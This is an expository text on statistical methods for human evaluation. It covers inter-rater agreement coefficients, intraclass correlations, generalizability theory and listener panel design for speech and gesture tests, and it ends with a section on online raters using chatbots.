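One item is enough only when its meaning is clear, as it probably is in "How easy was this voice to follow?" Trust in a robot is harder to capture in one question, because a person may trust its competence but not its intentions. Several items are also worth using when each person judges a system only once, after a long conversation, because researchers then cannot average out rating errors over many clips.

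## Agreement among raters

An average over many listeners is informative only if they respond to the same differences between clips. Researchers check this by comparing different people's ratings of the same clips and summarising the result in a coefficient of agreement. The value depends heavily on which coefficient they choose. Suppose, for example, that three people rate six clips from 1 to 5.

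| Clip | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 3.11 |

Raters 1 and 3 chose the same number only once, for clip 6. But they mostly agreed about which clips were better, and rater 3 was stricter.

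### Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure is the share of clips on which two raters chose the same number, which is 17% for raters 1 and 3. Some of that agreement could be luck, so Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned their own scores to the items at random. For raters 1 and 3, P_e is 19%, so kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

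Plain kappa treats a 5 against a 4 as complete disagreement, just like a 5 against a 1, which suits unordered categories better than ratings. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The penalty is proportional to the gap between the two ratings with linear weights, and to the square of the gap with quadratic weights. Raters 1 and 3 have a weighted kappa of 0.32 with linear weights and 0.59 with quadratic weights. The ordinary correlation between their ratings, which is not affected by rater 3's strictness, is 0.87. A paper could therefore correctly report anything from −0.03 to 0.87 for these two raters, depending on the statistic it used.

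*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, which covers ordered scales in medicine, describes linear weights as easier to interpret than quadratic ones but says that only quadratic weights give an estimate of reliability.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger panels, James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes Fleiss' kappa, which treats the categories as unordered, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle ordered ratings and clips that some raters skipped. The formula for alpha is

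alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same clip, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the table, whichever clips they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, D_o is 1.33 and D_e is 3.74 for the three raters, so alpha is 0.64.

All these coefficients can be low even when raters agree on almost everything. Suppose two people check 100 clips for glitches. Both find none in 90 clips, and each reports a glitch in five clips where the other hears nothing. They agree on 90% of the clips, but two people who each picked five clips at random would agree on 90.5% on average, so kappa is −0.05. Statisticians used to call this the kappa paradox. According to the medical guide, the low value reflects the sample, which is reasonable here because there is no evidence that the two people can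 find the same glitch.

*LabInstruct* (2026), a test of generated videos of laboratory procedures, is a milder case. Four raters answered checklist questions about each video with "yes", "no" or "unjudgeable". Pairs of raters agreed on 80.7% of the answers on average, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.57. These figures imply that about 55% agreement would be expected by chance.

Some indices overstate agreement. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two people rate each of 8,617 texts on five-point scales and reported an agreement of 0.84. Their index, r_wg, compares the variance of each text's ratings with the largest variance possible on the scale. Two raters who chose randomly between 4 and 5 without reading the texts would score above 0.9. The average rating was 4.33, so the 0.84 is weak evidence that the raters could tell a good text from a mediocre one.

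### The intraclass correlation

An intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates reliability directly. To calculate it, the researcher first splits the variation in the table into parts.

The six clip averages have a variance of 1.585, and the three rater averages have a variance of 0.454. The remaining variation is residual noise. A rating's residual is the rating minus the clip's average, minus the rater's average, plus the overall average. For example, rater 1's score for clip 2 has a residual of 5 − 4 − 3.5 + 3.11 = 0.61. The squared residuals add up to 2.56, and dividing by (6 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 10 gives a noise variance of 0.256.

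A little of this noise also gets into the averages. Each clip average comes from three ratings and each rater average from six, so

V_true = 1.585 − 0.256/3 = 1.50

V_leniency = 0.454 − 0.256/6 = 0.41

V_residual = 0.26

These three numbers give four different ICCs.

| | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 1.50 / (1.50 + 0.41 + 0.26) = 0.69 | 1.50 / (1.50 + 0.67/3) = 0.87 |
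| Consistency | 1.50 / (1.50 + 0.26) = 0.85 | 1.50 / (1.50 + 0.26/3) = 0.95 |

Absolute agreement counts differences in raters' leniency as error, while consistency ignores them. In the notation that James lists, ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) measure absolute agreement, and ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) measure consistency. ICC(3,k) equals Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of questionnaire items.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that a rater who gives higher numbers throughout is a problem for a researcher who wants every face rated above 5, but not for one who only wants to rank faces by attractiveness. Likewise, consistency is enough for comparing systems that the same listeners rated, but a claim that a voice reached 4.1 needs absolute agreement.

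If each clip has its own set of raters, as is common online, the researcher cannot separate leniency from other noise. A third form, ICC(1), is meant for that design. It is misleading when the same people rate everything and some are stricter than others. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating the single-rater version of all three forms. If the values are nearly equal, the raters are about equally strict. If consistency is higher than absolute agreement, as it is here, some raters are systematically stricter.

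### A narrow range of quality

Now suppose the test had included only the three best clips. The ratings of clips 1, 2 and 3 stay exactly as they were.

| | All six clips | Clips 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| V_true | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| V_leniency | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| V_residual | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| ICC, one rater, consistency | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| ICC, one rater, absolute agreement | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The coefficients fall because the clips are more alike, as in the earlier example with clips of similar quality. The raters' residual noise is smaller, and their leniency is about the same.

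*Optimizing Reliability of Real-Time Sonographic Examination and Scoring of Joint Synovitis* notes that two ICCs for scores of inflamed joints can differ just because one group of patients varies more than the other. Similarly, a team running a listening test can raise its ICC by adding an obviously bad system, without making the comparison between its best systems more precise. The variances are more useful than the ICC, because a reader can use them to work out what the ICC would be for a different set of clips.

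### Gestures rated singly and in pairs

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) most directly compares agreement in ratings of gestures with agreement in pairwise choices. The clips came from three versions of one gesture model. The full version used both the sound and the words of the speech, the second used only the words, and the third only the sound. In an earlier study, removing the sound had made the gestures slightly worse, and removing the words had made them much worse.

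Of 130 people recruited online, 100 passed the attention checks. Each saw ten pairs of clips, and the figure spoke the same sentence in both clips of a pair. One clip showed the full version and the other showed one of the two remaining versions, which was the same in all ten pairs. Participants judged every pair twice. In one part, they saw the clips side by side and chose the one with the more human-like movements, or said they were equal. In the other, they rated each clip from 1 ("not at all" human-like) to 5 ("extremely"). Some people did the ratings first, and others began with the side-by-side comparisons.

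| | Ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for the average of 12 raters | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa for one rater | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Time per pair of clips | 31 seconds | 25 seconds |

Both differences in agreement were statistically significant. The difference in time was also significant, although people could play both clips at once only in the pairwise part. When asked which method they preferred, 56% chose pairs, which is not significantly different from half.

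The two methods put the clips in a similar order. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.44 when Wolfert and colleagues left out pairs judged equal and 0.46 when they included them. At 0.46, the methods agree on the order of about 73% of all possible pairs of clips. Both sets of scores are noisy, with reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.77, so the expected rank correlation would be only about 0.49 even if ratings and choices measured exactly the same quality, assuming roughly normal distributions. The two methods therefore agree almost as well as their noise allows, although this may be partly because the same people used both.

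In both the ratings and the choices, the full model had a bigger advantage over the version without words than over the version without sound.

The gap between 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for pairs probably exaggerates the advantage of pairs for comparing systems. Wolfert and colleagues measured absolute agreement, so differences in strictness between raters lowered the ICC for ratings but could not affect choices between two clips. A consistency ICC, which excludes those differences, might have narrowed the gap. The questions also differed slightly, since the rating question was about how human-like "the agent" was and the pairwise question was about the character's movements.

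### From one rater to a panel

The ICCs in this experiment are for an average of 12 people, and the kappas are for one. The Spearman-Brown formula converts between the two. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for r gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

For ratings, r is 0.62 / (12 − 11 × 0.62), or 0.12. For pairwise choices, it is 0.22. These values are close to the weighted kappas of 0.14 and 0.23, as expected, because quadratic-weighted kappa is nearly the same as a single-rater ICC.

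The formula can also estimate how many raters a test needs. A reliability of 0.80 requires 4 × (1 − r) / r raters, or about 30 for ratings and 15 for pairwise choices. If each person takes 31 seconds to rate a pair of clips or 25 seconds to choose between them, each pair would take about 15 minutes of total rater time with ratings and 6 minutes with choices.

The formula assumes that the extra raters are like the first ones and make independent errors. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on 353 pairs of words that 13 people had rated for similarity in meaning. They collected two new sets of ratings, each with 13 ratings per pair. Krippendorff's alpha between the new sets was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages of 13. The formula predicted the reliability for every panel size very well from only two ratings per pair in one set.

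Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting reliability both for a single rater and for the average of several raters. The single-rater figure shows how hard the task is or how clear the instructions are, and the figure for the average shows how far to trust the scores that people will use. Recent studies that report both have found that the two can differ widely.

*ParsVoice* (2025) tested synthetic Persian speech with about seven listeners per clip. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) had people rate how strongly human-written political statements appealed to evidence or intuition. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) had three people rate how well emojis chosen by language models captured the emotion of a sentence.

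| Quality rated | One rater | Average | Raters in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of gestures (Wolfert and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.62 | 12 |
| Naturalness of speech (*ParsVoice*) | 0.42 | 0.82 | 7 |
| Intelligibility of speech (*ParsVoice*) | 0.37 | 0.81 | 7 |
| Similarity to a speaker (*ParsVoice*) | 0.15 | 0.59 | 7 |
| Appeal to evidence (German statements) | 0.14 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Emotional fit of emojis (Sadab and Sakhawat) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 3 |

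The single-listener figures from *ParsVoice* are Krippendorff's alphas and the others are ICCs, but the formula links the two columns well in every row.

The German study describes its averages as strongly reliable, which is too generous for most of its texts. The formula gives an average reliability of 0.62 for ten raters, but only 300 of the 1,300 texts had ten ratings. The other 1,000 had five, for which the formula gives 0.45.

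### Low agreement, stable systems

All these figures are for single clips or texts. A team ranking systems averages ratings over many stimuli and many raters, so its ranking can be stable even when raters agree poorly about each stimulus.

Steen and Markert (2021) measured both kinds of stability in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*. They used 100 news articles, each with one summary from a reference set and four from summarisation programs of the time. Sixty people rated the summaries for coherence on a seven-point scale. Each person rated the summaries of five articles, and three people rated each summary, for a total of 1,500 ratings.

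Krippendorff's alpha for individual summaries was 0.22, far below any usual standard. Steen and Markert then split the ratings at random into two halves that shared no raters or articles, as if two teams had run the study independently. They correlated the five systems' average scores in one half with those in the other. Over 1,000 splits, the average correlation was 0.96.

A rough calculation shows how both figures can be true. In each half, a system's average comes from 150 ratings. If those ratings have a variance of 2.5, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the noise in the average has a variance of about 2.5/150, or 0.017. The five systems' averages ranged from 3.52 to 5.25 and had a variance of 0.43. Reliability is then about 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.017), or 0.96.

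The split-half correlation of 0.96 depends on that wide range, just as an ICC does. Steen and Markert found no statistically significant difference between two of the five sources, the reference summaries (4.33) and one program (4.17). The correlation therefore means that another panel would also find the best system best and the worst one worst, though that panel might rank those two sources in a different order.

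Steen and Markert also had people rank the five summaries of each article. For coherence, ranking raised alpha from 0.22 to 0.43 and the split-half correlation from 0.96 to 0.98. For repetitiveness, ranking lowered alpha from 0.27 to 0.18 and the correlation from 0.95 to 0.91. Most summaries contained no repetition, and the ranking allowed no ties, so people probably had to order some summaries arbitrarily.

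### Error or taste

Averaging ratings removes disagreement among raters, but researchers differ on whether this is desirable. The average is closer to the truth than any single rating if raters disagree because they were careless or misunderstood the question, but there may be no single truth if they disagree because they like different things.

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, argue for the second view. They tried to write clear instructions for judging questions about a passage of text, like those a program might generate for a reading test. They revised the instructions over several rounds of trials and discussion. In the last round, agreement among seven raters was still below 0.67 on all four criteria, and as low as 0.11 on one.

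When the raters explained their answers, most of the disagreements came from one of five sources:

- Style: some British raters found "in what city?" awkward and wanted "in which city?"
- Knowledge: "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" made sense only to people who knew the television series *Doctor Who*.
- Assumptions: one rater would not assume that "the Panthers" in a passage were the Carolina Panthers in the question.
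- Inference: a passage told where a book was printed, and raters disagreed about whether it also told where the book was published.
- Attention: some raters didn't notice that a question about the Palace of the Four Winds said "Windows".

Amidei and colleagues conclude that low agreement among raters is inherent to language. They fear that instructions strict enough to eliminate it would favor systems that produce bland, unnatural text. They propose an acceptable range of agreement for each task, with both a lower and an upper limit, because very high agreement may mean that the task was too constrained. But they give only a rough idea of how to find these limits.

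Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) say in *RankME* that researchers too readily blame low agreement on individual preferences, and that a better test design also helps. Their method, in which people compare several texts while scoring them on a continuous scale, made ratings significantly more consistent than traditional methods did.

These positions are compatible, because disagreement can be partly taste and partly error. Among the five sources above, missing the word "Windows" is an error that a second reading would correct, while a preference for "which" is taste. Knowledge of *Doctor Who* is neither, and whether it should count depends on who the questions are for. An agreement coefficient treats all of these alike. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that using such coefficients assumes that variation is bad and that each item has one correct answer,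 which may be false for questions of perception, such as how readable a text is.

Asking the same people to rate the same items again would help separate differences in taste from mistakes. A rater who dislikes the phrase "what city" today will probably dislike it next week, while a rater who overlooked a word may notice it the second time. Amidei and colleagues also recommend paying more attention to whether each rater's own ratings are consistent. But a stable disagreement isn't always a matter of taste, since a rater can misunderstand an instruction the same way twice.

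The usual cut-offs for acceptable agreement conflict. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised in 1980 discarding data with an agreement below 0.67. Another common scale, from 1977, calls anything between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". The kappa of 0.57 in *LabInstruct* is therefore moderate on the 1977 scale but too low by Krippendorff's standard. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations of generated text. Only 24 reported any measure of agreement, and nine of those used a coefficient that did not suit their data. Most of the reported values were below Krippendorff's cut-off.

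Their solution is to report correlation alongside agreement, because a strict judge's ratings and a generous judge's ratings can still rise and fall together. Krippendorff had objected that correlation shows only whether one person's ratings predict another's, not whether they match. This objection matters little when everyone rates every system, but it still holds when different people rate different systems.

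### Systems, stimuli and raters

For a comparison between systems, it matters less whether disagreement is error or taste than whether it concerns the systems. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with several sources of error, provides a way to find out. It splits the variation in ratings among systems, stimuli and raters, and then among their combinations:

- System and rater: some listeners prefer A's voice and others prefer B's.
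- System and stimulus: A reads questions badly, but B reads them well.
- Stimulus and rater: one listener dislikes a particular sentence, whoever reads it.

If every rater scores every system on every stimulus, general leniency, hard sentences and one listener's dislike of a sentence all drop out of the comparison. The reliability of the systems' average scores is then

G = V_system / (V_system + V_system,rater / n_r + V_system,stimulus / n_s + V_rest / (n_r × n_s))

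Here n_r is the number of raters and n_s is the number of stimuli. Adding stimuli shrinks the last two terms but not the second. For example, if three listeners happen to like deep voices and most people don't, playing those three another thousand sentences will not reveal that their preference is unusual.

Sadab and Sakhawat broke down the variation in ratings from their own emoji test. Eight language models each summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and the same three people rated every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Differences between raters made up 22.1% of the total variation, and differences between sentences made up 18.8%. Differences between the models, which the test was meant to measure, made up 0.7%.

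An ordinary analysis found 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models significant, but none remained significant when Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population. Leaving out one rater changed which model ranked first in two of the three cases, and one model ranked first with one pair of raters and last with another.

The raters disagreed partly because they responded differently to the number of emojis. For each extra emoji, one person's ratings rose by 0.33 on average, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. These differences may reflect taste rather than judgements of whether the emojis fit the emotion. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with the same number of emojis, the ranking changed almost completely.

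They estimated G at 0.34 and calculated that reaching 0.80 would take 27 raters with the same 290 sentences. With three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 raters looks too low. Their results imply a V_system,rater of about 0.068, so with three raters we would expect the second term alone to give the eight averages a variance of about 0.023, but their actual variance was 0.014. The usual calculation therefore leaves no variance to attribute to real differences between the models, so these ratings are no evidence that a larger panel would find any.

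Two papers disagree about how to spend a fixed budget. Steen and Markert found that one rating per summary, spread over more summaries, compares systems better than several ratings of each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which simulated tests while keeping track of who rated what, recommends collecting more ratings per item. The same formula depends on the number of different raters as well as the number of stimuli, so extra ratings from the same few raters would help little under either plan. Steen and Markert had 1,500 coherence ratings, less than a quarter as many as the emoji test, but they came from 60 people instead of three. Their ranking was much more stable, partly because of the larger panel and partly because their systems differed far more in quality.

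## How many raters, and which

If 20 people give 50 ratings each, the resulting 1,000 ratings contain far less information than 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people, because someone who is generous to the first clip will probably be generous to the other 49. The standard error estimates how far an average typically falls from the score an unlimited panel would give. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the ratings by the square root of their number, as if every rating came from a different person.

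The design effect corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. This ρ is an intraclass correlation like those in the previous section, but with ratings grouped by rater instead of by clip. A high value is undesirable because it means that scores depend heavily on who gave them. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the design effect corrects it.

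Suppose ρ is 0.14 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The table shows four ways to collect 1,000 ratings.

| Raters | Ratings each | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 7.86 | 127 | ±0.14 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.66 | 273 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.26 | 442 | ±0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 | ±0.05 |

With 20 raters, the true standard error is 2.8 times the usual one. Asking the same people for more ratings would hardly help, because however many clips they rated, their ratings would be equivalent to at most 143 independent ones (20/0.14).

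Listeners who all rate the same systems can still differ in which they prefer. The speech team can allow for this by calculating A's lead over B for each of its eight listeners. Suppose the leads are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −0.2, which average 0.2. If the team treats its 160 pairs of ratings as independent and their differences have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is ±0.16 and A's lead is significant. If it treats the eight leads as the data, the margin is ±0.24 and the lead is not significant.

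### Repeating 113 listening tests

In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) checked the usual standard errors by rerunning 113 of Google's crowdsourced speech tests within about a year of the originals. Each test collected one rating for each of about 1,000 clips. In the MOS tests, listeners rated the naturalness of one system from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. In the comparison tests, they heard two systems and rated which sounded better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale.

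| Result | Correlation between runs | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| MOS of one system | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Difference between two systems' separate MOS tests | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Direct comparison of two systems | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Camp and colleagues found that the scores of single systems were highly repeatable, but the differences between paired systems were less repeatable. Most pairs contained systems of similar quality, so the errors of two separate panels were large relative to the differences. When they instead paired each system with another at random, the correlation for differences rose to 0.95. They recommend direct comparisons over separate MOS tests, especially for similar systems, though the margins of error of the two rank correlations overlap. They did not test the speech team's design, in which the same listeners rate all the systems.

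Camp and colleagues then used the size of the changes to check the standard errors. If a standard error is correct, two runs of a test should differ by about 1.13 standard errors on average. Based on the usual standard errors, the average difference for the MOS tests should have been 0.024, but it was 0.068, 2.8 times as large. For the direct comparisons, it should have been 0.029 but was 0.050, about 1.7 times as large.

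Errors of this size make many published confidence intervals unreliable. If every standard error were too small by a factor of 2.8, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true score only about half the time, or about three-quarters of the time if the factor were 1.7.

Resampling whole listeners, a method called the cluster bootstrap, largely solved the problem. A computer draws listeners at random, allowing repeats and keeping each listener's ratings together, until the new sample is as large as the original. It then calculates the average. After 10,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of these averages is the new standard error. The method predicted an average difference of 0.069 for the MOS tests and 0.045 for the comparisons, close to the real figures. Correcting with the design effect worked about equally well.

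Camp and colleagues also shuffled the ratings among listeners before resampling, and the standard errors fell almost to their usual size. The larger errors therefore came from similarities among each listener's ratings, not from drawing ratings in large blocks.

The corrected standard errors are less useful for predicting how much a particular test's results will change when it is repeated. Among the MOS tests, their rank correlation with the actual change was 0.38, compared with 0.06 for the uncorrected ones. Among the comparisons, they predicted the changes no better than the uncorrected ones. Some people may have taken part in both runs of a test, so completely new panels might have differed more.

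### Shorter sessions

Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, studied two reasons why results can differ between tests. One is which raters are picked, and the other is that each rater's behaviour changes over time. For example, a listener may become stricter after an hour or stop paying attention. The standard confidence interval of a single test cannot account for either source of error. Giving each rater fewer clips made results more reproducible at no extra cost.

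The saving is smaller if each new person needs instructions, a headphone check and practice. If this preparation takes as long as c ratings, the most efficient number of ratings per person is

m = √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If ρ is 0.14 and preparation takes as long as 20 ratings, the best number of clips per rater is about 11. It falls to about six if preparation takes only as long as five ratings. These figures apply to estimating one system's score. Longer sessions do less harm when everyone rates every system, because a rater's leniency no longer adds to the error.

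### At least 30 listeners

Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, found that more than 60% of the speech synthesis papers they examined from a 2014 conference tested with fewer than about 20 listeners, and around 40% with ten or fewer.

One study tested how many listeners are enough by taking random subsets of the listeners from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. Listeners in that test rated ten synthetic voices and natural speech, and they included 50 paid native speakers in soundproof booths. With 30 of these paid listeners, the order of the systems correlated at more than 0.98 with the order from the full panel. Most of the remaining changes in order came from two pairs of systems that kept swapping places.

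Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and at least 150 ratings for each average, with each listener hearing several examples of every system. They advise using considerably more listeners online, where nobody controls the equipment.

Their figure of 30 is probably too low for comparing two good systems. The Blizzard systems differed widely, and each subset was part of the full panel it was compared with, which raised the correlations. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) also finds that comparing closely matched models takes more raters than researchers typically recruit.

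The speech team can estimate how many listeners it needs from its eight listeners, whose leads have a standard deviation of about 0.29. It would need about 17 listeners for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.2, and about 67 for a lead of 0.1, since halving the lead quadruples the number needed.

### Why sentences cannot replace listeners

These numbers apply only to the team's 20 sentences. A claim about the systems in general also has to allow for the choice of sentences. The standard error of A's lead is then

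√(2 × (V_system,rater / n_r + V_system,stimulus / n_s + V_rest / (n_r × n_s)))

where n_r is the number of listeners and n_s the number of sentences. The variances are those from generalizability theory in the previous section. The table uses invented values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.45, which are consistent with the eight leads above.

| Listeners | Sentences | Ratings per system | Standard error of A's lead |
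|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 0.077 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 0.064 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 0.055 |
| 8 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.071 |
| Unlimited | 20 | Unlimited | 0.055 |

Forty listeners and 40 sentences give about the same precision as 20 sentences with an unlimited number of listeners. With only 20 sentences, a test would detect a true lead of 0.1 less than half the time, however many listeners took part. Adding sentences for the same eight listeners has a similar limit, as in the emoji test.

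Adding stimuli only partly makes up for having fewer people. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* simulated studies that compared groups of people, not systems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, researchers needed 450 people with one stimulus, 300 with two and 205 with 16.

Many speech tests cover more sentences without lengthening each session by dividing listeners into as many groups as there are systems. Each group hears a given sentence from a different system, so nobody hears a sentence twice, but every system's version of every sentence gets rated. When Wester and colleagues compared such groups in the Blizzard data, the systems' averages varied substantially between groups. Each group had only four or five of the paid listeners, so the variation probably reflected differences in taste as well as which sentences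 each group heard from each system.

A team can estimate the three variances from a pilot test and then choose how many listeners and sentences to use. *How Many Raters Can Be Enough* used this approach on six datasets from second-language speech research to predict how reliability would change with more raters or items.

### The same voices on eight panels

A larger panel gives more precise results, but only for the kind of people in it. Chiang and colleagues, who tested different wordings with three text-to-speech systems, also played the same clips to different kinds of listeners. They recruited most of the listeners on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and others on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and at their own university in Taiwan.

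| Panel | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, anyone | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| MTurk, good work record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| MTurk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| MTurk, United States | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| MTurk, United Kingdom | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| MTurk, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
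| Prolific, United States | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| University students | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

VITS came first on all eight panels here, and only the order of the other two systems changed. Chiang and colleagues report at least three rankings of the systems, but that count includes the tests with different wordings. The panels disagreed more about how close the systems came to a human speaker. MTurk workers with a good record gave VITS and the recordings the same average, while Prolific listeners rated VITS a full point lower. A team could therefore have claimed that VITS matched human speech or that it fell well short, depending on where it recruited.

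Results from the American panels suggest that many MTurk workers were not listening carefully. The gap between FastSpeech2 and the human recordings was 0.14 on MTurk and 1.31 on Prolific. Chiang and colleagues suggest that Americans may be more tolerant of unnatural speech, but such tolerance cannot explain a difference between two American panels. Raters who choose numbers without listening would narrow every gap.

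The Prolific result is less certain than it looks, because only nine people gave all the ratings. In the wording experiment, the panel with descriptive labels was another nine American native speakers on Prolific. They answered the same question about the same clips with the same labels, but ranked Tacotron2 first and rated FastSpeech2 0.25 points higher than the first nine did. The reported confidence intervals were only about 0.1. With 50 ratings per person for each system and the illustrative ρ of 0.14, they should have been nearly three times as large.

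Readers usually cannot tell what kind of panel produced a score. Chiang and colleagues surveyed 80 papers from a 2022 conference. Of these, 62 did not name the recruitment platform, 68 did not explain how they selected workers or handled invalid answers, and only nine gave the listeners' location.

### Checks that exclude honest raters

In the listening test in the third row of the table, listeners heard ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one synthetic reading, and chose the one that sounded more natural. Of 90 MTurk workers with good records, only 29 chose the human recording at least eight times. About five would have done so if everyone had guessed. A good work record was therefore weak evidence that someone could hear the differences.

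But the test could also exclude careful listeners. Suppose someone always recognises FastSpeech2 as synthetic but hears no difference between the other two systems and a person. They would get four pairs right and guess on the other six, so they would fail about two times in three. Excluding such people almost automatically raises the human recordings' lead, so the lead a team then reports is partly a result of the test.

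Removing raters who disagree with the majority causes the same problem. Suppose 20 listeners prefer A by 0.5 points and ten prefer B by 0.7, so A leads by 0.1 overall. If the team drops the five listeners whose ratings are furthest from the average, and all five prefer B, A's lead rises to 0.26. Agreement also rises, which makes the exclusion look like an improvement.

A fairer check has an answer that doesn't depend on taste, such as a clip in which the voice tells the listener to select 2. Mercer (2026) tested checks of this kind on 11,114 Americans in a Pew Research Center study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, by asking whether they had done four things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. Removing them reduced the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from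 7% to 1%.

Another check in the same study made the sample worse. It kept only people whose name and address matched a voter database, which excluded 64% of respondents. Among those left, the share who said yes to almost everything rose to 12%. Most of those excluded had declined to give their details, and they had answered more carefully than those who gave them.

Mercer also warns that many attention checks confuse honest people, and that looking for respondents who answer very fast or always pick the same option misses most of the bad ones. In a listening test, a run of identical scores may be correct if the clips are equally good. Playing a few clips twice and comparing the scores is safer, because a person with unusual taste can still be consistent. The team should choose its rule for excluding raters before seeing which system is ahead, and report the scores with and without them.

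### Native speakers and experts

Wester and colleagues also compared the three kinds of listeners in the Blizzard data. The paid native speakers' ranking was closest to the whole panel's, although they were the smallest group. Volunteers, who listened online with whatever equipment they had, found the fewest significant differences in naturalness. Speech experts found many, but their ranking of how well the voices matched the original speaker differed most from the whole panel's.

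The paid listeners were also native speakers and sat in quiet booths, so this comparison cannot show which of the three advantages made the difference. The expert results suggest that training sharpens opinions without making them representative. An expert may notice a faint buzz that most customers would miss. Experts are therefore useful for finding faults, but a risky substitute for the public when a team wants to know which voice people will find more natural.

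Chiang and colleagues' Taiwanese students, who spoke fluent English as a second language, ranked the systems in the same order as the Prolific listeners in the table, but put FastSpeech2 only 0.68 points below the human recordings, about half the gap on Prolific. Non-native listeners may therefore be able to rank clearly different systems but underestimate the differences between them. The experiment with Japanese speakers of English showed that familiarity with the accent also matters, so "native" is too broad a description for a panel. For example, listeners from Glasgow, including some whose first language isn't English, should rate a voice for hospital announcements there.

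### Raters who ask a chatbot

Online raters can now use a chatbot to answer some of the questions or have an AI agent complete the whole task. Recent estimates of how often this happens vary enormously, mostly because they cover different platforms and measure different things.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used it at least weekly, with 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, but 68% of them had used it for at least one, which explains how surveys of workers can give much higher figures. In one survey described by Stanford's business school, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used such tools in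 some of their survey work.

Slightly more than half of the AI-assisted submissions included help with a rating, a choice or another short fixed answer, but Prolific's optional detector of AI-written answers screens only open-ended ones. Sehgal and colleagues may have missed some cases, since most of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the study did not collect. The study may also overestimate AI use, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably ask it for help more often than the average worker.

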